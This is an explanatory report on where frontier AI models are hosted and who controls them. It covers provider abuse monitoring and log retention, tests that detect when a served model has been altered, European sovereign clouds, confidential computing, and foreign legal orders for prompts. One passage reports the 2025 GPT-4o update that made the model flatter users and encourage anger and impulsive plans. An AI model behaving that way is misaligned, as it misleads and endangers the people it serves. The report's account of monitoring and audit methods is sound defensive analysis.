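The next day Reuters reported that Anthropic would let businesses keep the 30 days of data on their own cloud infrastructure. Anthropic announced this system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud storage account and controls the keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, they send alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the system entered public beta in late November.

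Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successors with no retention. On Bedrock, this exemption runs until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For several months, Anthropic therefore went without records for these customers that it had called essential. Its real-time classifiers still screened their requests. In *Covered Models*, Anthropic reserves the right to change or withdraw the exemption.

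Customers are the most likely cause of the revision. Anthropic designed the new system with more than 100 of them, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Eight members of a group representing the security chiefs of large American banks helped define who would hold the data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data. Competition may have affected the timing, but Reuters' source said the change had been in development for months, so OpenAI's preview can't have started it.

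The cloud companies had more influence over how the rule worked than over the rule itself. AWS, Google and Microsoft helped Anthropic build the new system, and AWS took over the human review on Bedrock. But when customers want zero retention for Claude, AWS still refers them to Anthropic, which decides who is eligible.

Governments influenced the revision mainly through rules they had already imposed on their own banks, hospitals and law firms. Many of these customers could not let an outside company's staff read privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. Such rules apply to a bank because of where it does business, so it would have had the same reason to object if the servers had been abroad. Neither Anthropic nor the press reports credit the government of a country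 hosting the model with any part in the revision.

### Privacy against evidence

A company that stores nothing cannot leak a customer's prompts or surrender them to a foreign court. For a German hospital, this protects patients better than a promise about where the server is. But if someone uses a model to plan an attack, investigators who arrive a week later will find no record of the conversation at the provider. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question can look harmless to someone who hasn't seen the other.

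The arrangements of 2026 divide access to this evidence in different ways.

| Arrangement | Who holds the prompts and answers | Who can investigate an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, as AWS described it in June | AWS, with permission to share them with Anthropic | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Bedrock by October | AWS | AWS staff |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer's staff |
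| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer's staff; OpenAI sees only the type and severity |
| Zero retention without added monitoring | Nobody | Nobody can review the content later |

Customer storage may help a government investigate one of its own companies. If the Frankfurt insurer from the opening example keeps its logs in its own account, German officials can demand them directly, without going through AWS or Anthropic. But they would have to know which company to ask, and ask before the records expire. They would also depend on the honesty of a customer who may be the one misusing the model. An attack spread across several companies would be harder to find, since no single company would hold all the records. Anthropic says its system can connect activity across accounts, but does not say in its announcement whether those accounts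 can belong to different customers.

Local storage can even come with fewer records. OpenAI's *Your data* sets out the terms for storing customers' content outside the United States. In most regions, customers must first get approval for one of two privacy settings, both of which generally keep prompts and answers out of the logs OpenAI uses to detect abuse. Europe also allows two settings with limited retention. In seven of the ten regions, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, OpenAI promises to store content locally but not to run the model there. An Indian official investigating misuse could therefore find that the data centre in India held no abuse logs of the conversation and had not run the model.

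OpenAI has also kept the power to make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers, if it tells them in writing beforehand. Its staff may then, in some cases, read content that its classifiers flag when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Neither this power nor Anthropic's depends on where the customer's data is stored.

### New behaviour under an old name

Businesses that build software on a model usually want the model to stay the same, so developers offer pinned versions. OpenAI, for example, lists a version of GPT-5.5 dated 23 April 2026. A customer that specifies this version in its requests should keep getting the same weights after OpenAI releases a newer one.

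Pinning lasts only until the developer retires the version. In 2025, Anthropic's published policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which gives customers time to test a replacement but no right to keep the old model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many users complained. Under AWS's promise about earlier Claude models, a hospital can avoid the 30-day rule by staying on Opus 4.8, but only while Anthropic and AWS keep offering it. Only a customer with its own copy, such as a government running a frozen model on an isolated network, can keep using a model after the developer retires it.

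Pinning a model's version also doesn't stop the parts around the weights from changing. Fable 5, for example, came back in July with the same name but a new classifier. An operator can rewrite a system prompt just as freely.

A developer can change a model's behaviour considerably without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its automated evaluations and trials with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Within days it changed the system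 prompt to reduce the flattery, and then restored the earlier version.

A model's behaviour can also change by accident, and by different amounts on different hosts. In August and September 2025, three technical faults made some of Claude's answers worse. One sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. According to Anthropic's post-mortem, this fault affected 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour, while on Bedrock the share peaked at 0.18%. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, and a regulator that tested only the Bedrock service could easily have missed it too.

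### Testing which model is being served

A language model's output is partly random, so two different answers to the same question do not prove that anyone has changed the model. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 60 times in 100 when asked for a European capital, and an altered copy does so 45 times. Comparing many answers to many questions can reveal the difference, which a single answer from each cannot show.

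Gao, Liang and Guestrin turned this idea into a statistical test in their 2024 paper *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the service under examination and to a trusted copy of the model, called the reference. A simple formula scores how similar any two answers to a prompt are by comparing their text position by position. The tester then calculates

gap = (average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the reference's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

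If both sets of answers come from the same model, an answer from the service should resemble the reference's answers as closely as it resembles the service's other answers, so the gap should be near zero. Statisticians call this gap the (squared) maximum mean discrepancy. The last step is to check whether it is larger than chance alone would produce.

The researchers tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for example by compressing the weights, adding a hidden watermark to the text or training the model further. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, each of which gave customers access to one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints, or 35%, gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's weights. The test cannot show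 the cause, but a company may have compressed a model to save money or made a mistake in its software.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) showed that tests based only on a model's text work poorly when a provider makes a subtle change or substitutes another model for only some requests. Tests work better if the service also reveals the probabilities the model gave to possible next words, but many services don't. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) presents a test that uses these probabilities. It requests a single token (a word or part of one) and checks whether the average probabilities have shifted since earlier requests. This method can detect a single step of further training and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier tests.

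Gao's team found that eleven endpoints differed from the original Llama models, a comparison it could make because anyone can download Llama and run it. A host state has no such reference copy of a closed model like Fable 5. It can save the model's answers on the first day and repeat the questions every week, as Chauvin's method does. This can reveal that something has changed, but not whether the change was to the weights, the system prompt or a filter. It also can't show whether the first day's model was the one the developer had safety-tested. Comparing answers from Stockholm with answers from Virginia would expose a difference between the two sites, but would miss an update made to both at the same time.

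The developer could supply reference answers, but the host state would be relying on the company it wanted to check. A government laboratory that tests models before release is a better source. CAISI, the US testing body, or Britain's AI Security Institute could record a model's answers to a secret set of prompts, then run the same prompts again after the launch. Other governments would need those laboratories to share their results, and the comparison would work only if the laboratory had tested the model with the same filters and settings that customers receive.

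Having the servers inside the country could help officials detect changes to the model's weights. Swedish officials could, in principle, order AWS to calculate a cryptographic hash of the weights stored in Stockholm each month. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so officials could tell whether the stored weights had changed without seeing them. They would still have to trust AWS that it was using this file to answer customers' requests, and the hash would not cover a system prompt or classifier stored elsewhere.

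## European sovereign clouds and the models they offer

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026 in Brandenburg, the German state around Berlin. It has European staff, German operating companies and its own login system. In early November, AWS's table of models by Region listed only two models for the sovereign cloud, both early versions of Amazon's own Nova. European customers who wanted Claude or GPT on AWS had to use the ordinary Regions.

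### A separate copy of AWS in Brandenburg

AWS divides its cloud into partitions, each with its own accounts and control systems. Frankfurt, Stockholm and Virginia are in the same partition, so one account works in all three. GovCloud, for American public bodies and their contractors, is in another. The European Sovereign Cloud is a new partition with a single Region, `eusc-de-east-1`.

Wittig (2026), in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)*, describes moving his company's software to this cloud in its first months. He found that AWS had built separate systems for checking users' identities and permissions, looking up internet addresses, and issuing the certificates that prove a site is genuine. A fault in the American login system should therefore not lock out customers in Brandenburg. AWS also keeps the account information customers create, such as roles and permissions, inside the EU unless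 they choose otherwise.

Only EU residents handle operations, technical support and customer service for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud. AWS is gradually moving towards a workforce of EU citizens, according to a Korean news report, 최's *AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* (2026). Citizenship matters because an American engineer living in Potsdam is an EU resident but is still subject to US law.

German companies run AWS's European sovereign cloud, but they are subsidiaries of the American company. In China, by contrast, AWS leaves the operation of its Regions to outside companies. Kathrin Renz heads the German operating company and Stéphane Israël manages the European service as a whole, according to Fröhlich and Söldner in *AWS Sovereign Cloud*. AWS plans to invest €7.8 billion by 2040 and to add smaller sites in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal.

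Keeping the sovereign cloud separate from the rest of AWS has drawbacks. In March Wittig counted about a dozen missing services and found two groups of data centres where he had expected at least three. The same two people answered all his support requests, and he wondered how the European team would solve difficult faults without its American colleagues. AWS has since filled some of the gaps, but in September its workplace assistant, Quick, was still not on the sovereign cloud's service list, as Dina (2026) reported in *Amazon Quick is now available on desktop*.

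### Google's software under a French operator

Google holds a minority stake in S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence and technology firm Thales (LeMagIT, *Cloud « souverain »*, 2026). S3NS runs Google's cloud software in French data centres with its own staff. In December 2025 it obtained SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's strictest qualification for cloud services. SecNumCloud caps the share that non-European companies may own, so a cloud wholly owned by Amazon cannot qualify. Microsoft has similar arrangements with Bleu in France and Delos in Germany.

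The two structures divide control differently.

| | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling owner | Amazon | Thales |
| Read customer data | AWS's EU staff, if a service gives them access; by design, nobody at AWS during inference on Bedrock | S3NS staff, if a service gives them access |
| Install patches | AWS's EU staff, with Amazon's software | S3NS staff, with Google's software |
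| Switch the service off | AWS's EU staff, whose owner is Amazon | S3NS |
| Supply new software | Amazon | Google |

If Washington ordered Google and Amazon to stop serving Europe, the effects would differ. Google could stop sending updates, but it does not run the machines, so S3NS could continue with the software it already had. S3NS would have more trouble over time, as hackers found flaws that only Google knew how to repair. Amazon could order its own subsidiary to close the Brandenburg service. The German managers might refuse if German law required them to, but they would be defying Amazon, which appoints them. Amazon has promised that selected EU staff will have a copy of the source code they would need to keep the cloud running.

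Under the June export order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to supply Fable 5 to S3NS or AWS's German subsidiaries, because they would all have counted as foreign persons.

### Few models, and none from the frontier

AWS publishes a table showing where each model on Bedrock can run. The rows below come from the early November 2026 version. "EU routing" and "worldwide routing" refer to AWS's EU and global profiles.

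| Model | Sovereign cloud, Brandenburg | Ordinary Region, Frankfurt | GovCloud, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro and Nova Lite | On site | EU routing | On site |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not listed | EU or worldwide routing | On site |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not listed | Worldwide routing only | On site |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | Worldwide routing only | Not listed |
| Gemma 4 31B | Not listed | On site | On site |

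Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 follow the same pattern as Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2, a later version of Anthropic's most capable public model, was not in the table for any Region.

Gemma 4, a family of open-weight models from Google, may be missing from the table by mistake. 최 reported on 25 September that AWS had put three Gemma 4 models on general sale in the sovereign cloud, the first open-weight family there. According to the report, AWS would process every request in Brandenburg and would not offer worldwide routing. AWS's guide to the sovereign cloud refers customers to the table for the list of available models, so either the table or the report must be wrong. The table is more likely to be out of date, because 최 names the models and gives the technical address for reaching them.

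At a conference in Hamburg in May, Amazon said it would add other models, including Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon's *Sovereignty without compromise* also promised Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models "in the coming months". As of November, the table listed none of these for Brandenburg.

Gemma 4 is a strong model for its size. AWS's *Introducing Gemma 4 models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) cites a score of 39 for the largest version on an index of general ability run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, against a median of 15 for open-weight models of similar size. That version has 31 billion weights, though, and Google designed it to be cheap to run. A ministry that chose it would get a useful assistant for summaries and simple programming, but one much less capable than Fable 5.1.

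Customers can also install an open-weight model themselves. Since 7 May they have been able to rent machines in Brandenburg with up to eight Nvidia L4 chips (AWS, 2026). Each chip has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the largest machine has 192. Gemma 4 31B fits easily, since it needs about 62 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Qwen3 Coder, a Chinese open-weight model with 480 billion weights, would not fit because it would need 240 gigabytes even if compressed to half a byte per weight.

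Frankfurt is the better choice for a customer who cares only about where a model runs. AWS runs OpenAI's open-weight models there, along with several from Alibaba, Nvidia and the French company Mistral, without sending requests to another Region. However, even the ordinary Regions in the EU do not offer every European model. AWS runs Mistral Large 3 in the United States, Tokyo, Mumbai, Sydney and São Paulo, but nowhere in the EU.

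AWS does not say why Claude is unavailable in Brandenburg. The separate partition cannot be the whole explanation, because GovCloud is also separate and has both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. GovCloud also received OpenAI's open-weight models in April, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Brandenburg may lack enough powerful chips. Developers may also hesitate to send their most valuable weights to a new site with a small staff, or to one that the US government could force them to leave.

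Anthropic lets its weights leave AWS's own buildings if it accepts the security there. On 2 December AWS began offering Claude inside customers' data centres, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations expand their* (2026). The customer provides the space and electricity, and AWS installs and operates the machines to Anthropic's security requirements. A government can share the machines among its agencies as part of a national AI programme. Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, and the Turkish bank Akbank are among the organisations considering the service. A state could therefore own the land, the building and the power supply and still depend on an American operator to run the model.

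### Running a model without reading the prompts

Cloud companies have long encrypted data on disks and on the way to the server. But a chip normally decrypts the data into memory before working on it, and an administrator with full control of the server can then copy that memory.

AWS's answer is "zero operator access", which means that administrators cannot log in to the machine that handles the prompts. They can restart it or install approved software through a narrow set of commands, none of which displays a customer's data. AWS built Mantle, the newer software that runs models on Bedrock, on this principle and promises that its staff can never see prompts or answers. Amazon says the latest version of Nitro, the hardware and software that control AWS's servers, extends this protection to Amazon's own AI chips and to Nvidia's.

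Here the customer is trusting AWS to have designed the system as it describes. Confidential computing reduces that trust by having the chip itself produce evidence. A typical exchange has six steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip sets aside a protected area of memory, called an enclave, and encrypts its contents with a key that never leaves the chip.
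3. The chip calculates a hash of the software it loads into the enclave.
4. The chip signs the hash with its secret key. The signed statement is called an attestation.
5. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.
6. If both are right, it encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave returns the answer in the same way.

A large model runs mostly on AI chips, so the customer must check those chips as well as the main processor, and the link between them must be encrypted. The method can also protect the model's developer. Anthropic, for instance, could send encrypted weights to a foreign data centre and release the key only to an enclave running software it had approved, so that the operator could store the weights but not decrypt them.

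An attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. If the approved software logs every prompt, its hash will still be correct. To rule out such logging, someone has to read the source code or trust a person who has.

### What the host state could still see

Both designs hide prompts from the host state as well as from the operator. If German police seized a server in Brandenburg, they would find encrypted disks, and the memory's contents would disappear when they cut the power. If a court ordered AWS to hand over yesterday's prompts, AWS could truthfully say it had never been able to read them.

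By default, AWS also stores no prompts or answers from Gemma 4 in the sovereign cloud, but according to 최, it reserves the right to keep some data from certain models to detect abuse. Zero operator access covers only inference, so if AWS later stores a readable copy for its reviewers, a court can demand it. Officials can also ask for account names, payment details and times of use, which AWS needs to run the service. They would usually have to go to the customer to learn what someone asked the model.

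A state with power over AWS could also order it to install a new version of the software that copies prompts before encrypting them. If AWS offered only zero operator access, customers might never notice, because AWS writes and approves the software. With confidential computing, a customer who checked the software's hash would see that it had changed and refuse to send anything. A government could still order AWS to record future prompts, but it would have trouble doing so secretly.

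Possession of the hardware gives a determined state one more route. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory, and used it to extract secret keys from protected systems made by Intel and AMD. A key that signs attestations would let an attacker make an unprotected server look like a protected one. Intel and AMD do not intend their systems to withstand physical attacks of this kind. A host state's intelligence service can get into a building more easily than almost any other attacker, so location gives it a real advantage here. But such an attack would be espionage, and a regulator could hardly use it for routine supervision.

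Attestation would also let a regulator confirm that a model had not changed, if the developer told the regulator which hash belonged to which tested version. The regulator could do this from any country, without seeing any prompts. Hosting a model domestically does not oblige companies to offer this check.

Neither design limits the operator's power to stop the service. AWS's staff in Brandenburg can shut down Nova Pro, even though they cannot read the prompts sent to it.

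### Grading clouds by their independence

Because "sovereign" can describe both Amazon's structure and Thales's, the European Commission has tried to define degrees of sovereignty. When it sought cloud services for its own use in late 2025, it scored bidders on eight criteria: strategy, law, data and AI, operations, supply chain, technology, security and environmental sustainability. It scored each criterion on a five-step scale of Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels (SEAL).

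| Level | Who has control |
|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | Companies outside the EU, under foreign law |
| SEAL-1 | Companies outside the EU; EU law applies on paper but is hard to enforce |
| SEAL-2 | EU law is enforceable, but the service depends heavily on foreign suppliers |
| SEAL-3 | Europeans have substantial influence, and foreign companies only a marginal role |
| SEAL-4 | Europeans have full control, with no critical foreign dependency |

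In April 2026 the Commission chose four consortia made up mostly of European providers and said it was satisfied with their quality and prices, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität*. The Commission wants other public bodies to follow its example.

The European Commission then turned the idea into a bill, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June. It would require member states to assess how much harm foreign interference could do to each critical public service and to buy cloud services accordingly. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises the bill's four levels. The last column below is an inference from each company's ownership, since no authority has yet graded either service under the bill.

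| Level | Main requirement | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | AWS's sovereign cloud and S3NS both qualify |
| 2 | Proven independence from countries outside the EU | Arguable for AWS; easier for S3NS |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff | Very difficult for AWS; possible for S3NS |
| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, with no foreign interference | AWS fails; Google's software is a serious obstacle for S3NS |

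Level 1 would be enough for data of low sensitivity. The highest level, for the most security-sensitive data, would exclude all non-European providers, according to Ströbele Romero. The rules apply to public purchasing, so a private insurer in Frankfurt could still use any cloud. In early November, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, were still preparing their positions. Both can change the levels before the bill becomes law.

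The levels are based on control of the service, the supply chain, data handling, the location of infrastructure and cybersecurity, according to *EU tech sovereignty package and Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) says they are meant to help public bodies judge whether a service is protected from foreign control. None of the five subjects covers how a model behaves, who has tested it or whether its developer announces changes. The Commission's earlier criterion on data and AI comes closest, since it considers how far Europeans develop, train and host the models. But that criterion concerns a model's origin, and European models can also be unsafe.

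A ministry could therefore buy cloud services at the highest level and run a model on them that no government laboratory had ever examined. The ministry might learn who writes the updates through the requirement for supply-chain control, but not whether an update had made the model more likely to help with a cyberattack. The EU addresses that question in a different law, the AI Act, which applies regardless of where the servers are.

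### The dispute over American sovereign clouds

AWS makes an engineering case for its European sovereign cloud. In a sponsored article, Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), its chief technologist for sovereign cloud, Mustafa Isik, divides sovereignty into two parts. Data sovereignty concerns where data is and who can reach it, and operational sovereignty concerns whether the service is independent, transparent and able to survive disruption. Isik argues that technical barriers, European staff and contracts can deliver both, and that customers also get the security of a very large provider. An AWS customer quoted by Amazon calls the service "the best of both worlds" because it keeps AWS's innovation and scale.

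This claim is reasonable for databases and ordinary software, but the model table contradicts it for AI. A hospital that moves to Brandenburg for the extra protection loses access to Claude and GPT, while one that stays in Frankfurt can use Opus 5.5 with EU routing. AWS can answer that the cloud is less than a year old and that its range of models is growing. That may prove right, but most of what was promised in May had still not been delivered by November.

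Critics doubt that German subsidiaries of an American company are legally independent of it, as Wittig notes. They worry that US authorities could order the parent to produce European data, and a Microsoft executive told the French Senate in 2025 that he could not guarantee otherwise. AWS's best reply is zero operator access, which means that it cannot read customers' prompts and so cannot hand them over. If the design works as AWS describes, it would keep prompts secret, but it does not address a US order to shut down the service or stop sending updates.

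The Commission's bill has critics on both sides. American cloud companies dislike its sovereignty levels, while the text uses "sovereign" or "sovereignty" 72 times in 129 pages without defining either, according to Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*. The European Pirate Party objects that the bill would speed up permits for data centres without limiting who may build them, which could strengthen the American companies already in the lead. AWS, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the EU cloud market and European providers 13%, according to a study for the European Parliament. The Commission estimates that the European share was about 29% in 2017, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). The Commission hopes that public contracts will reverse the decline. Defenders of the bill can point out that excluding American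 companies from every sovereignty level would leave many public bodies with no service to switch to.

In November, Bull, a French maker of supercomputers, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the company that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, announced plans for a European AI cloud that would combine servers built in France with Schwarz's own cloud, STACKIT. They promise Europe AI "entirely on its own terms" (Stan, 2026, *Bull and Schwarz Digits plan a sovereign European AI and cloud stack*). No American company would own or run this cloud, so the US government could not shut it down by giving the operator an order. Customers would still need a model, and could choose an open-weight one or a closed one from Mistral, whose home state is France. To run Claude, they would need Anthropic's weights and, under controls like those of June, an American licence.

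The Commission has become less interested in closing that gap. In February 2025 it announced "AI gigafactories", very large data centres in which Europeans could train frontier models. Its special adviser on industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, has since argued that Europe should put less effort into competing with the United States and China on such models and more into using AI in industry. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea in her annual speech on 16 September, saying that Europe needs its own computing capacity, above all for national security, but does not have to develop the frontier technology to gain the most from it. If the EU follows this course, more data centres will be under European control, but the companies that train the best models and decide when to change or withdraw them will remain abroad.

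## Legal orders for prompts and logs held abroad

A prosecutor who wants to know what someone asked a model usually sends a legal order to the company that has the logs. The company, the logs and the user may each be in a different country. American, Canadian and European authorities can all demand data stored abroad, though supporters of local hosting hope that keeping logs at home will let their own courts reach them and keep foreign courts out.

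### The CLOUD Act

In 2013 US prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 a federal appeals court in New York agreed that the warrant did not cover data stored outside the United States. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress changed the law by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act.

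The central provision, 18 U.S.C. § 2713 (reprinted by PolicyRisk), requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose the contents of communications, and any record about a customer, within its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) explains that the test is therefore control rather than location.

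A log that AWS keeps in Stockholm easily meets this test. A log held by a foreign subsidiary is a harder case, because some American courts ask whether the parent company has a legal right to obtain the data, while others ask whether it could obtain the data in practice. This matters for the German subsidiaries that run AWS's European Sovereign Cloud. In *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, Richard (2025) reads the act as covering the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and thinks it can also cover non-American companies with American customers.

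The act applies to electronic communication services, which let users send and receive messages, and to remote computing services, which offer storage or processing to the public. The large cloud providers clearly belong to the second group. OpenAI and Anthropic probably do too, since they process and store conversations for anyone who opens an account.

Investigators still need the same legal process as for data inside the United States, which depends on what they want. They normally need a search warrant for the contents of a conversation, and a judge grants one only on probable cause to believe the material contains evidence of a crime. A court order based on specific facts is enough for other records of how a customer used the service. Investigators can obtain a name, payment details and login times with a subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval in advance. In October 2025 Forbes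 reported the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. Investigators gave OpenAI prompts that a suspect had mentioned using, and asked who had typed them.

A provider can challenge an order within 14 days if it believes that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident and that disclosure could break the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The judge then weighs the interests of both countries, the penalties the provider would face abroad, the customer's nationality and location, and whether investigators could get the evidence another way.

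Only a government that has an agreement with the United States under the act can qualify. Britain's took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. The EU began negotiating in 2019 and still had no agreement at the end of 2025. Without an EU agreement, a provider defending a German customer has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which American judges consider other countries' interests but do not have to give way to them.

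These agreements also let each country's police send orders directly to the other's companies. Without an agreement, police must usually use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect the evidence. This often takes many months. The US Justice Department told Congress in late 2024 that Britain had sent American companies more than 20,000 requests in two years, nearly all for live interception, while the United States had sent British companies 63. Britain gained this access by treaty and did not need the servers to be on British soil.

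### Intelligence collection under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) works differently from the CLOUD Act, though European critics of American clouds often mention them together. Section 702 allowed American agencies to monitor foreigners outside the United States without a warrant and to compel American providers to help (Brookings, *A key intelligence law expires in April*, 2026). The monitoring was for foreign intelligence, so the target did not have to be suspected of a crime. A German trade official using an American chatbot could have been a lawful target.

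A special court approved the agencies' general procedures once a year, but not each target. The agencies used the provision to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners each year, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). Richard notes that the provision also covered servers outside the United States if an American provider managed them.

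Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not agreed on a renewal. Collection did not stop, because the surveillance court had already approved it until March 2027, according to EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, and that approval remains valid after the statute expires. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that companies must still obey directives that are in force and that the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. Unless Congress acts, once the approval ends the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

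Executive Order 12333 also allows American agencies to collect intelligence abroad by their own technical means, without needing a company's cooperation. Moving a log from Virginia to Frankfurt does not protect it from such collection, and may remove the protection of some rules that restrict surveillance inside the United States.

### What Microsoft told the French parliament

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned two Microsoft France executives, Anton Carniaux and Pierre Lagarde (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). The senators asked Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs, about data that Microsoft held through UGAP, which buys services for French schools and town halls. They asked whether he could guarantee under oath that this data would never go to the US government without the explicit agreement of the French authorities.

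He answered, "No, I cannot guarantee it," in the translation given by PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. That article leaves out the rest of his answer, which Kunert quotes in The Register as "but, again, it has never happened before". He meant that Microsoft had never handed French data to the US government without French consent, not that American authorities had never asked for it.

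According to heise's *Not sovereign*, Carniaux also said that Microsoft checks whether a request is precise and legally well founded, and can refuse it if it is not. He said that Microsoft must hand over the data if the request is valid, and that it tries to tell the customer but must first ask the US authorities for permission. PPC Land reports that Carniaux, citing Microsoft's transparency reports, also said such requests had affected no European company in recent years.

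Microsoft gave a slightly different account on 13 May 2026, when an inquiry by France's lower house questioned Microsoft, Google and AWS under oath. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) contains the transcript. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to any foreign authority, but had disclosed a private company's data in one case in the past three years. She did not name the company or give a date, so the disclosure may have happened after Carniaux testified.

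The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, pressed the companies on whether they would have to hand over French data if an American judge approved the request and every appeal failed. De Bilbao offered to reply in writing. AWS's Arnaud David called the question hypothetical, saying AWS had never given the US government data belonging to a company or government outside the United States. Google's Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes answered more directly that the company cooperates with judges, whether German, Canadian, American or French.

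These assurances are hard to check. David said AWS's figure included secret requests. But Geraud de Lescazes said American law lets Google publish only broad ranges for FISA requests, such as 0 to 500, and that Google's French staff know nothing more precise. The chairman, Philippe Latombe, did not see how a company could publish an exact count of requests it had to keep secret.

Geraud de Lescazes also said that Google receives nearly 15,000 requests a year in France, including court orders and administrative demands, and answers 80% of them. He did not say where the data was stored. France evidently gets a great deal of information from an American company by ordinary legal means, without having to search a data centre.

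Microsoft's main technical defence is that it cannot produce readable data if only the customer has the encryption keys. France's cybersecurity agency is less confident, because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too, according to Richard. Prompts must also be readable wherever the AI model runs, unless the provider uses one of the protected designs now found in some sovereign clouds.

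### A Canadian order to a French company

In April 2024 Canada's federal police obtained a court order in Ontario requiring OVH, a large French cloud company, to hand over subscriber and account information linked to four internet addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. OVH has a subsidiary and data centres in Canada, but the requested data was not stored there.

French officials told OVH that obeying the order would be illegal. France's 1968 blocking statute forbids companies to give certain information to foreign authorities except through treaties. The officials offered instead to deal quickly with a request for mutual legal assistance. In September 2025 Justice Heather Perkins-McVey of the Ontario Court of Justice refused to cancel the order. She reasoned that OVH did business in Canada and so had a virtual presence there, wherever it stored the data. OVH asked a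 higher court to review the decision.

France was both OVH's home state and one of the host states, but it could not prevent the Canadian court from claiming authority. OVH risked penalties in Canada if it refused the order and in France if it complied. A Canadian court could issue a similar order about a Canadian user of Mistral's models, or of any other European model sold in Canada.

EU law is meant to protect companies in this position. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's order for personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual assistance treaty. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with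 EU or national law.

If no treaty applies, a provider may hand over such data only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific, reasoned and proportionate. A court there must also be able to hear the provider's objection and take account of the interests that EU law protects. The provider must disclose as little as it can, and must tell the customer beforehand unless secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

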